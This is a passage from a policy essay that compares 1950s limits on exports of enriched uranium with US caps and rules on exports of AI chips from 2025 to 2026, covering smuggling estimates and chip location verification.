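Hafstad's memorandum supports Kemp and his co-authors on whether uranium enriched to just below 20 percent is safe in unlimited amounts. He accepted unlimited quantities only up to 10 percent, the lower end of their range, and accepted 20 percent only with a ceiling on the amount each country could have. By his criteria, Washington could export a reactor that needs tons of fuel only if it ran on uranium enriched to 10 percent or less.

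Hafstad was closer to Cosgrove and Read on how to choose a limit. They want governments to weigh the risk against the benefits of the reactors, as Hafstad did when he rejected a 10 percent cap because it would have made research reactors worse. He also thought that making a weapon from 20 percent uranium would take the utmost ingenuity, which is similar to Mark's description of the penalties as "quite tremendous."

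The memorandum is weak evidence on the weapons question. Hafstad reported the Los Alamos view of 10 percent uranium in one sentence, without the calculation behind it, and he warned that his own formula was of limited use at low enrichments. Mark's testimony 30 years later seems to support the 10 percent figure, but it may well rest on the same work, since he was already running the theoretical division at Los Alamos in 1954. He may also have been the source of the view Hafstad reported.

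The memorandum is also a poor guide to the drawbacks of a lower limit today. Hafstad compared 10 and 20 percent fuel for only a few small research reactors, and he had no reason to consider fast reactors or coated fuel particles. Reactor designers could now assess the drawbacks far better than he could, and the weapons laboratories could better answer the question about weapons.

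## 2025 and 2026: country caps on AI chip exports

While specialists were debating whether low-enriched uranium needed a quantity limit again, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that capped how much AI computing power most countries could buy through 2027. It issued the rule in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Donald Trump's administration announced that May, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Later quantity limits apply to particular companies, to sales to China and to remote use by Chinese companies.

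### Why the United States controls AI chips

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a program and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training the most advanced models requires thousands of specialized chips working together for months. Chips are also the easiest ingredient to control, because they are physical goods and most of the advanced ones depend on American technology. Model designs are often public, and a thief can copy a file of weights endlessly.

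The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 because it expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to more countries of concern, and to companies headquartered in the countries it worried about most, wherever those companies operated. These rules covered even small numbers of chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt with large numbers of chips going to the rest of the world.

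American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines its theoretical top speed with the length of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. When a chip's results differ across bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them.

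The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, just below that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. They also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that have high performance for their area. Without that second test, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by dividing a chip into several smaller ones.

TPP leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which matter for AI. Nvidia's H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better at many tasks.

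### Three groups of countries

The framework required a license to export controlled chips anywhere in the world, and then treated three groups of countries differently.

- **Partners:** Companies based in 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe, could generally buy chips for use there without a license if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
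- **Arms-embargoed countries:** BIS would continue to presume that it should deny licenses for China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under American arms embargoes, and for Macau.
- **The middle group:** Every other country, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, had a cap.

For a country in the middle group, BIS would normally approve licenses until the chips it had licensed there since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027.

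The rule describes the cap as a limit on "cumulative installed base". Chips that failed, left the country or changed hands no longer counted, so a country could replace them, much as the 1955 agreements let a country replace spent fuel. But the cap did not cover chips that had arrived before 2025.

BIS also required each applicant to show a purchase order or similar contract for the actual amount, and most licenses would have lasted only one year. These limits would have made it harder for a buyer to use up a country's allocation with speculative orders.

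### Converting the cap into chips

Dividing the cap by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips a country could buy:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The figure of 15,825 comes from the rule's limits for vetted data center operators, which are all exact multiples of it. BIS officials evidently planned those limits in round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

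Because the cap was set in TPP, a country could buy fewer chips if they were more powerful. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same cap allowed about 22,000 B200s.

A single cluster of 49,900 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, assuming the chips achieved 40 percent of their theoretical speed, or about 2 × 10^19 operations per second in total. BIS used 10^26 operations of training to mark the most advanced models, and the framework restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models above that threshold.

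So a country could stay under the cap and still train a model that BIS considered dangerous in early 2025. The cap could only keep the country behind the leading developers, who were increasing their computing power severalfold each year.

### Limits for individual buyers

The country cap was one of several quantity limits in the framework. The table converts the main ones into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | What it applied to |
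|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | One buyer |
| Country cap | 790 million through 2027 | 49,900 | Licensed chips in one country |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 | Licensed chips in one country |
| Vetted national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | One company in one country |
| Vetted national operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | One company in one country |

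The small-order exception let universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses buy chips without a license. A buyer had to certify that its purchases from all suppliers would stay within the annual limit, and exporters had to report to BIS. At the 40 percent rate assumed above, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, so one buyer's order was of little use for training an advanced model. BIS counted only licensed chips toward the country cap, so small orders apparently did not count. The framework did not limit the number of small buyers in a country.

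Data center operators could apply to become "validated end users" by accepting security requirements and a review by several government agencies. An approved operator from the middle group could then receive a separate limit for each country where it built. By 2027 that limit would be more than six times a country's default cap. Chips exported under it did not count toward the country cap, and several approved operators could build in the same country.

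Operators headquartered in the United States or a partner country could get a single authorization covering most of the world, with limits set as shares of their own computing power. They could put no more than 25 percent of that computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of up to 70,000 in India, more than India's default cap allowed.

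The country cap applied only to buyers that wanted more than a small order and had not passed the security review, so the framework did not limit the total computing power in a country.

A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 percent if it gave Washington satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given these assurances was empty.

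### The reasons for the caps

BIS was concerned that chips sold to one country would end up in another, and cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It believed that exports to any country, even an ally with strong export controls, carried some risk of theft or diversion. A cap limited how many chips could be diverted through unvetted buyers in any one middle-group country, though smugglers could still have used buyers in several countries.

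The agency also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in places where it thought misuse was less likely. It argued that spreading advanced AI in stages would give officials time to study the risks of each generation of models and developers time to find ways to reduce them. Countries in the middle group could still train all but the most advanced models.

Finally, BIS expected the caps to encourage companies to apply for vetted status, since a company that accepted the security requirements could buy far more chips. The agency would then get information about where the chips were and some say over how operators protected them.

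For the vetted operators' limits, BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need in each period and set the limits about twelve months behind those estimates. It published no comparable calculation for the 790 million figure. The resulting limit of 50,000 chips may have been a compromise between security and trade, but BIS did not explain it in the rule.

### Objections and withdrawal

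Before the rule was published, many American technology companies warned that it would disrupt and harm their business, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would doubt whether they could get enough American chips and might turn to Chinese suppliers.

The European Commission also objected, arguing that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, had caps, although they share a single market with partners such as France and Germany.

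The docket record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 public comments on the rule. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal two days before the comment period ended, so the best guide to how it would have replied is the reasoning it had already published. It argued that most buyers would not notice the caps, because they could make small orders without a license and use American AI models over the internet as before. That argument is reasonable for a Polish hospital, but not for a Polish company that wanted to build its own large cluster. The company could have applied for vetted status, but a French competitor would not have needed to apply.

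Smith's objection is harder to assess. The framework covered chips made abroad with American technology, but a country could still have bought chips that China was willing to sell in defiance of American rules. Whether many countries would have done so depends on the quality and supply of Chinese chips.

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, and promised a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS argued that the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The same day, it warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's, could violate American export controls. The new administration shared the concern about Chinese competition,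 but it tried to deter buyers from choosing Chinese chips rather than limit the supply of American ones.

BIS therefore never refused a license because a country had reached its cap. There is no evidence of how accurately BIS could have counted the chips, how many governments would have offered assurances, or whether buyers would have found ways around the limits.

The announcement did not repeal the framework, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving some doubt about which rules still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that companies headquartered in China still needed a license for advanced chips even when they operated elsewhere. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the framework did not affect this requirement, because it dated from 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been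 able to get high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

### Approvals for the Gulf states

After the withdrawal, the administration negotiated large sales one at a time. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

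That November, the Commerce Department authorized much smaller purchases by two Gulf companies. G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The GB300's TPP is at least as high as the B200's. At 36,000 TPP per chip, each approval comes to at least 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the framework's default cap for a country.

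These approvals also combined a quantity limit with security conditions, but each applied to a single buyer. The framework's default caps were published in advance, so any country in the middle group knew roughly what to expect. Under the new approach, a country's supply depended on what its government and companies could negotiate.

### Sales to China as a share of American sales

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that he would let China buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. The bureau had presumed that it should deny such exports, but it would now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory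 bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the first limit, while the B200 is far above it. TPP does not measure memory, and the bandwidth limit partly makes up for that.

For each product, the rule also limits the total TPP exported to China and Macau to 50 percent of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total includes shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could export up to 100,000 to China. If it later shipped another 100,000 in the United States, the limit would rise to 150,000.

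This limit has no fixed maximum. Once a manufacturer has sold more than about 100,000 H200s in the United States, it can apply to sell China more than the roughly 50,000 chips that the framework would have allowed Poland or India by default. BIS can still refuse any application. But the limit for China, the main target of the controls, can exceed the default that officials had considered suitable for most friendly countries a year earlier.

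The purpose had changed. BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's capability or supply, and to keep exports from taking manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026).

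The buyer must screen its own customers and keep military users from reaching the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before every shipment, though it may test only a sample. For the 50 percent limit, BIS relies instead on the exporter's sales figures, which it says it will routinely verify.

### Remote use by Chinese companies

A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in another country. Limits on physical exports to China did not cover this, so BIS tried to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

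The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center abroad that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP.

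That equals about 760 H100s, less than half the number the framework would have let an ordinary buyer order each year without a license. At the 40 percent rate, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could in principle rent a smaller amount from each of many separate data centers, but training an advanced model usually requires fast connections between chips. BIS also counts data centers together if an operator has linked them to share work.

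The rule does not cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. Data centers already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. If they do not, they risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

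BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers unusually likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The agency set no quantity limit for the five countries, but it warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. The warning puts some pressure on them to police the chips themselves.

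The same rule formally repealed most of the framework, including its controls on model weights, but kept its exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology. BIS said the framework had "never been enforced".

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Some members of Congress want tighter limits on sales to China than the administration has set. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Supporters of stricter controls want the final version to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the plan in July.

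On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled for the first time that he supported adding the chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the measures and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

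The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The ban would depend on how powerful a chip is, regardless of how many a country buys.

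## Where uranium limits and chip caps are alike and where they differ

A ban based only on how powerful a chip is would resemble American policy on research reactor fuel since 1978, which restricts enrichment but not quantity. The country caps of 2025 were more like the six-kilogram clause of 1955. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from arms races to reactor safety, but describes none that compares fuel limits with chip caps. The comparison below appears to be the first published.

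### Earlier nuclear comparisons

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from Eisenhower's program most directly. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep chips away from countries outside the agreement. O'Keefe argues that controlling chips would support the whole arrangement, as controlling highly enriched uranium (HEU) supports nuclear agreements. He also warns that a country might accept shared chips and then break its promises. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) faced the same problem in 1955 and responded by leasing the fuel and limiting how much a country could hold.

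In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should control chips as they control enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) described the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a nonproliferation regime. Belfield expected governments to keep strengthening them, but six months after the paper appeared, the US government allowed sales of H200 chips to China.

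An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the most detailed technical comparison. It likens training a model to enriching uranium, since both are slow, expensive processes that governments could monitor. In this version of the analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. The appendix notes that the supply chain for chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on one company.

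In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) thinks inspectors could check a treaty on AI training by keeping accounts of chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of uranium. By his rough calculations, these inspections would cost about the same as those governments already accept for nuclear material, or less. But someone would first have to develop ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets.

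In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium. They also argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

These writers compare chips to different things, which affects the choice of precedent. Uranium goes into a weapon, whereas a chip performs work, and it performs more the longer it runs. If Sastry and colleagues are right that a chip is like a centrifuge, the closest nuclear precedent for a chip cap may be the 2015 Iran deal's limit of about 5,000 centrifuges rather than the 1955 fuel limit.

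### How the two schemes match

| Feature | Uranium, 1955 to 1958 | Chips, framework of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | No fuel above 20% enrichment until the exceptions of 1956 | Controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for some chips |
| Quantity | 6 kg of contained U-235 per country | 790 million TPP per country |
| What counts | American fuel in the country at any time | Licensed chips from 2025 to 2027 that are still there |
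| Small amounts | Gram quantities of HEU | 1,700 H100s per buyer per year |
| Reward for oversight | Weapon-grade fuel under comprehensive safeguards | Up to double the cap, or separate limits for vetted companies |
| Ownership | Lease and return | Sale |

Contained U-235 and total processing performance (TPP) both multiply an amount by a measure of quality, so a buyer can trade quality for quantity under either limit. Both units probably undercount quality. Six kilograms of U-235 was much more useful to a bomb-maker at 90 percent enrichment than at 20. Likewise, of two clusters with the same total TPP, the one with fewer, faster chips usually loses less time passing data between chips.

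The quality limits differed, however. The 20 percent ceiling kept countries from getting fuel enriched beyond that level. The chip threshold only set where controls began, and a country in the middle group could still buy the most powerful chips on the market as long as it stayed under the cap. The January 2026 rule for China is closer to the 1955 clause because it combines a ceiling on chip performance with a limit on quantity, although the quantity limit grows with American sales.

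Uranium enriched to a few percent is harmless in any quantity, but no grade of chip is. Sastry and colleagues know of no fundamental reason why someone could not train a model on a large number of linked gaming processors. Training would be slower, and in 2024 it was not yet practical with processors spread across many sites.

The exemption for small orders was much looser for chips. A country would have needed hundreds of exempt HEU shipments to make a weapon, but thirty chip buyers, each ordering the maximum, could have matched their country's cap in a year. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, criticizes the lack of any country-wide limit on these orders, each of which could be worth $42.5 million. The AEC's 1958 rule for natural uranium avoided this problem by setting limits for each buyer and each country.

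Both schemes gave more to recipients that accepted more oversight, but the AEC dealt with governments, while the chip framework let a company qualify on its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of G42, an Emirati AI company that could have received a higher limit by making security commitments and promising not to use the chips to violate human rights. According to rebuilding.tech, such a company also had to be able to show that its chips had not left the approved country. The AEC never required anything comparable of an individual reactor operator.

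### Is there a weapon's worth of computing power?

Hafstad based his 1954 ceiling on the uranium needed for one crude weapon. The nearest equivalent for chips is the threshold of 10^26 operations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used for the most advanced models. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips allowed under a country's cap could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, or almost 19 times as many in three years.

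A cap based on Hafstad's principle would have kept a country from reaching 10^26 operations even once in three years. That cap would have been about 2,700 H100s, or 5 percent of the actual cap. Even a single small buyer could have exceeded this lower cap. A company that ordered its 1,700 license-free H100s every January would have passed 10^26 operations in about two and a half years.

So the chip cap was not a limit of one weapon's worth, and BIS did not present it as one. It worked more like a centrifuge limit, which controls how long a task takes:

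time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each)

The Iran deal used the same logic to lengthen breakout time to at least a year. But the enrichment work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium is fixed by physics, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that better algorithms may significantly reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires. If they halved it every year, a cluster with one-eighth of the computing power needed for a task in 2025 would have enough in 2028.

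Meanwhile the leading developers keep adding chips, so a country under a fixed cap falls further behind them. Over time, the cap therefore becomes less effective at preventing any particular capability and more of a burden on companies that want to compete. The six-kilogram limit also became more burdensome as reactors grew more powerful, but it remained as protective as before because a weapon still needed the same amount of uranium.

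Uranium thresholds are imprecise too, so imprecision alone is not a fair reason to dismiss a computing threshold. Experts have proposed anything from 6 to 75 kilograms of U-235 as the significant amount for uranium just below 20 percent enrichment. Those figures rest on different assumptions, but everyone agrees that a bomb will not work below some amount. The 10^26 computing threshold, by contrast, marks a model's size, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that size.

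Kahn and Horowitz go further and argue that AI has no such point, though they allow that superintelligence might create one. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a bomb's yield does not help, because the 1955 clause was useful only if it prevented an explosion altogether. A threshold for one danger, such as help with designing a pathogen, might be more defensible, but it would still have to change as training methods improved.

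### Leased fuel, sold chips and rented computing power

The 1955 clause limited what a country held at any time, while the chip cap counted exports over three years. But a country's licensed imports would have been close to its holdings of those chips, because chips that failed or left the country stopped counting and most chips last longer than three years.

The more important difference is that stopping supplies puts less pressure on a chip buyer than it did on the operator of a powerful research reactor, which needed new fuel within months. The AEC also owned both the fresh and the spent fuel, whereas a chip buyer owns its chips outright and can go on using them for years. In this respect chips are more like the heavy water in CIRUS, which gave Washington little leverage once India had it.

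BIS has some leverage because chips lose value as better ones appear. A company that lost access to new chips would soon be at a disadvantage, though it would keep the capability it already had. The AEC, by contrast, could shut a reactor down by cutting off its fuel.

A company can train a model on chips in another country, so a cap on chip exports to its home country does not limit what it can do elsewhere. The 2025 framework did not count rented computing power toward the cap for the customer's country. The uranium program has no real counterpart to this remote use, because nobody can make a bomb from fuel that stays in another country's reactor.

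Renting is the closest equivalent to the old fuel lease. The owner keeps the chips, can measure how much computing power a customer uses, and can cut off access immediately. O'Keefe includes access to finished models and reserved computing capacity among the benefits that countries could share. Either would largely solve the problem he raises of a country breaking its promises and keeping the chips, because the country would never have them. But customers would depend on a foreign supplier every day, and many governments want their own AI infrastructure to avoid this.

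A finished model is harder to control than the chips used to train it, which Sastry and colleagues consider a major limit of the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapon designs have circulated, but they haven't enabled most countries to build a weapon, because the material is so hard to make. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets others skip the expensive training. Users still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. A country could therefore stay well under its chip cap and still have a model it could not have trained.

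### How many chips go missing

A supplier can count what it exports more easily than what a country holds. The AEC knew what it had shipped, but years later American records often did not show where the uranium was. BIS could likewise have added up the TPP on its licenses, but the licenses would not have shown whether the buyer kept the chips.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the chip caps an admission that enforcement has practical limits. Officials could not watch every buyer, so they tried to reduce the number of surplus chips that might reach China. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, explains that earlier controls on named companies and uses had mixed results because Chinese buyers worked through other companies and third countries. The AEC adopted its mass limit before it had carried out any inspections,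 whereas BIS turned to caps after other controls had proved easy to evade.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the best recent estimate of smuggling, puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and 13 times the default cap for a country in the middle group.

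Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up alleged diversions from court cases and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diversions, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

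Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, or about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together and compares it to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

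Two cases account for most of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list. In the larger, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* that the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels to the boxes of fake servers, so that American officers would think the real ones were still in Southeast Asia.

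In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than twice a country's default cap. Nobody has proved that they went to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer under American scrutiny, apparently the same company. It also found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

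Megaspeed's case gives some support to the caps. If BIS had enforced the framework from the start of 2025, one unvetted company could not have imported so many chips into Malaysia or Singapore after that date. But Megaspeed could have applied for vetted status, which had a limit of up to 320,000 H100s per country by 2027. The result would then have depended on whether officials noticed anything wrong during the review, or later checked that the chips were still there.

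### Checking where a chip is

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls assume that officials can check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent restricted users from getting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls provide no means of doing any of this.

Uranium is easier to identify physically. Inspectors can weigh it, measure its enrichment and detect its radiation, while a smuggled chip gives off nothing that a border guard could detect. But a chip can respond to electronic questions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most popular proposal. A server at a known location sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum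 distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Adding delay would only make the chip look farther away. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to copy its secret identity key or defeat the system in some other way.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version of location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more cautious. They call the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and favor a central system of signals with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They think it would produce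 useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that advocates have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that the system reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. In the Supermicro case, the fake servers' failure to answer a signal would have been informative, but genuine servers that nobody had installed yet would not have answered either. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

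The Chip Security Act, one of the measures supporters want in the annual defense bill, would require a way to verify that exported chips had not gone to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among inspections, company statements and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do it, but Nvidia put nothing in writing.

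Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's March 2026 version calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips around. She notes that nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits, but Baker's history shows that these took a long time to win acceptance. In the IAEA's early years, governments would have considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. Under the agency's strongest agreements, inspectors can now get access to some sites with two hours' notice.

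Even a perfect location system would cover only chips that have it. Officials would still have to estimate how many older chips a country held, as American agencies had to do with uranium they exported before they kept proper records.

### Commercial pressure and what the 1958 change bought

The uranium history suggests that a supplier country loosens a cap when customers need more than it allows and selling beyond it serves the supplier's commercial interests. West Germany and Denmark needed more than six kilograms within months, and American manufacturers wanted to sell fuel they already knew how to make. By the 1970s, officials were raising the ceilings to match expected orders.

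The pressure on the chip caps was similar and came sooner. Under the preliminary Emirati agreement of May 2025, G42's yearly share alone would have been roughly 4.5 times the country's three-year default cap, assuming chips like the B200. The administration later also allowed some sales to China. According to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), it accepted the industry's argument that China already had advanced technology and American companies should compete there. Some China experts replied that a country with comparable chips would not need to smuggle so many.

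Tang and Tran (2026) found another weakness in the commercial argument in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluding that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but did not appear to be slowing China's effort to replace American technology. Supplying HEU had also failed to discourage South Africa from enriching its own uranium.

Still, the chip caps are weak evidence that such limits always erode. The uranium limit gave way under several years of use, while a new administration withdrew the chip caps before any country had reached one. Commercial interests do not always win, either. American officials brought back the 20 percent enrichment limit after 1978, although many reactor operators lost performance, and in late 2026 BIS tightened its rules on remote use despite the cost to data center companies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are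 not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and a fast-growing gray market would undermine any single point of control over chips, even if governments never gave in to industry.

Relaxing the uranium limit was arguably a reasonable trade. The mass limit could not have lasted long if research reactors were to become more powerful. In return for relaxing it, the AEC required countries that wanted weapon-grade fuel after 1958 to accept stronger safeguards than those of 1955.

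Baker's history supports this argument. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s governments let the agency extend them to all the nuclear facilities they declared, and in the 1990s many also accepted inspections designed to find secret ones. All the strongest systems Baker studied grew out of weaker ones. So if a supplier gets a modest inspection right in exchange for a larger quota, that right could become more valuable over time.

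But the AEC gave up the protection that small quantities provided well before inspections were strong enough to replace it. Inspection had barely begun in 1958, and in 1981 the IAEA was still far behind its own plans. The major improvement came in the 1990s, after Iraq had run a secret weapons program close to sites that inspectors were visiting. There is no documented case of American research fuel ending up in a weapon, though better inspection may not be the reason.

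The chip framework similarly allowed more chips to companies and governments that accepted more oversight. When the administration withdrew the caps in May 2025, it gave up the limit for every country and got no new inspection rights in return. It did attach conditions to the Gulf sales it approved that November. The law firm Steptoe had warned in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that separate deals with individual governments could fragment the controls and make diversion to China easier.
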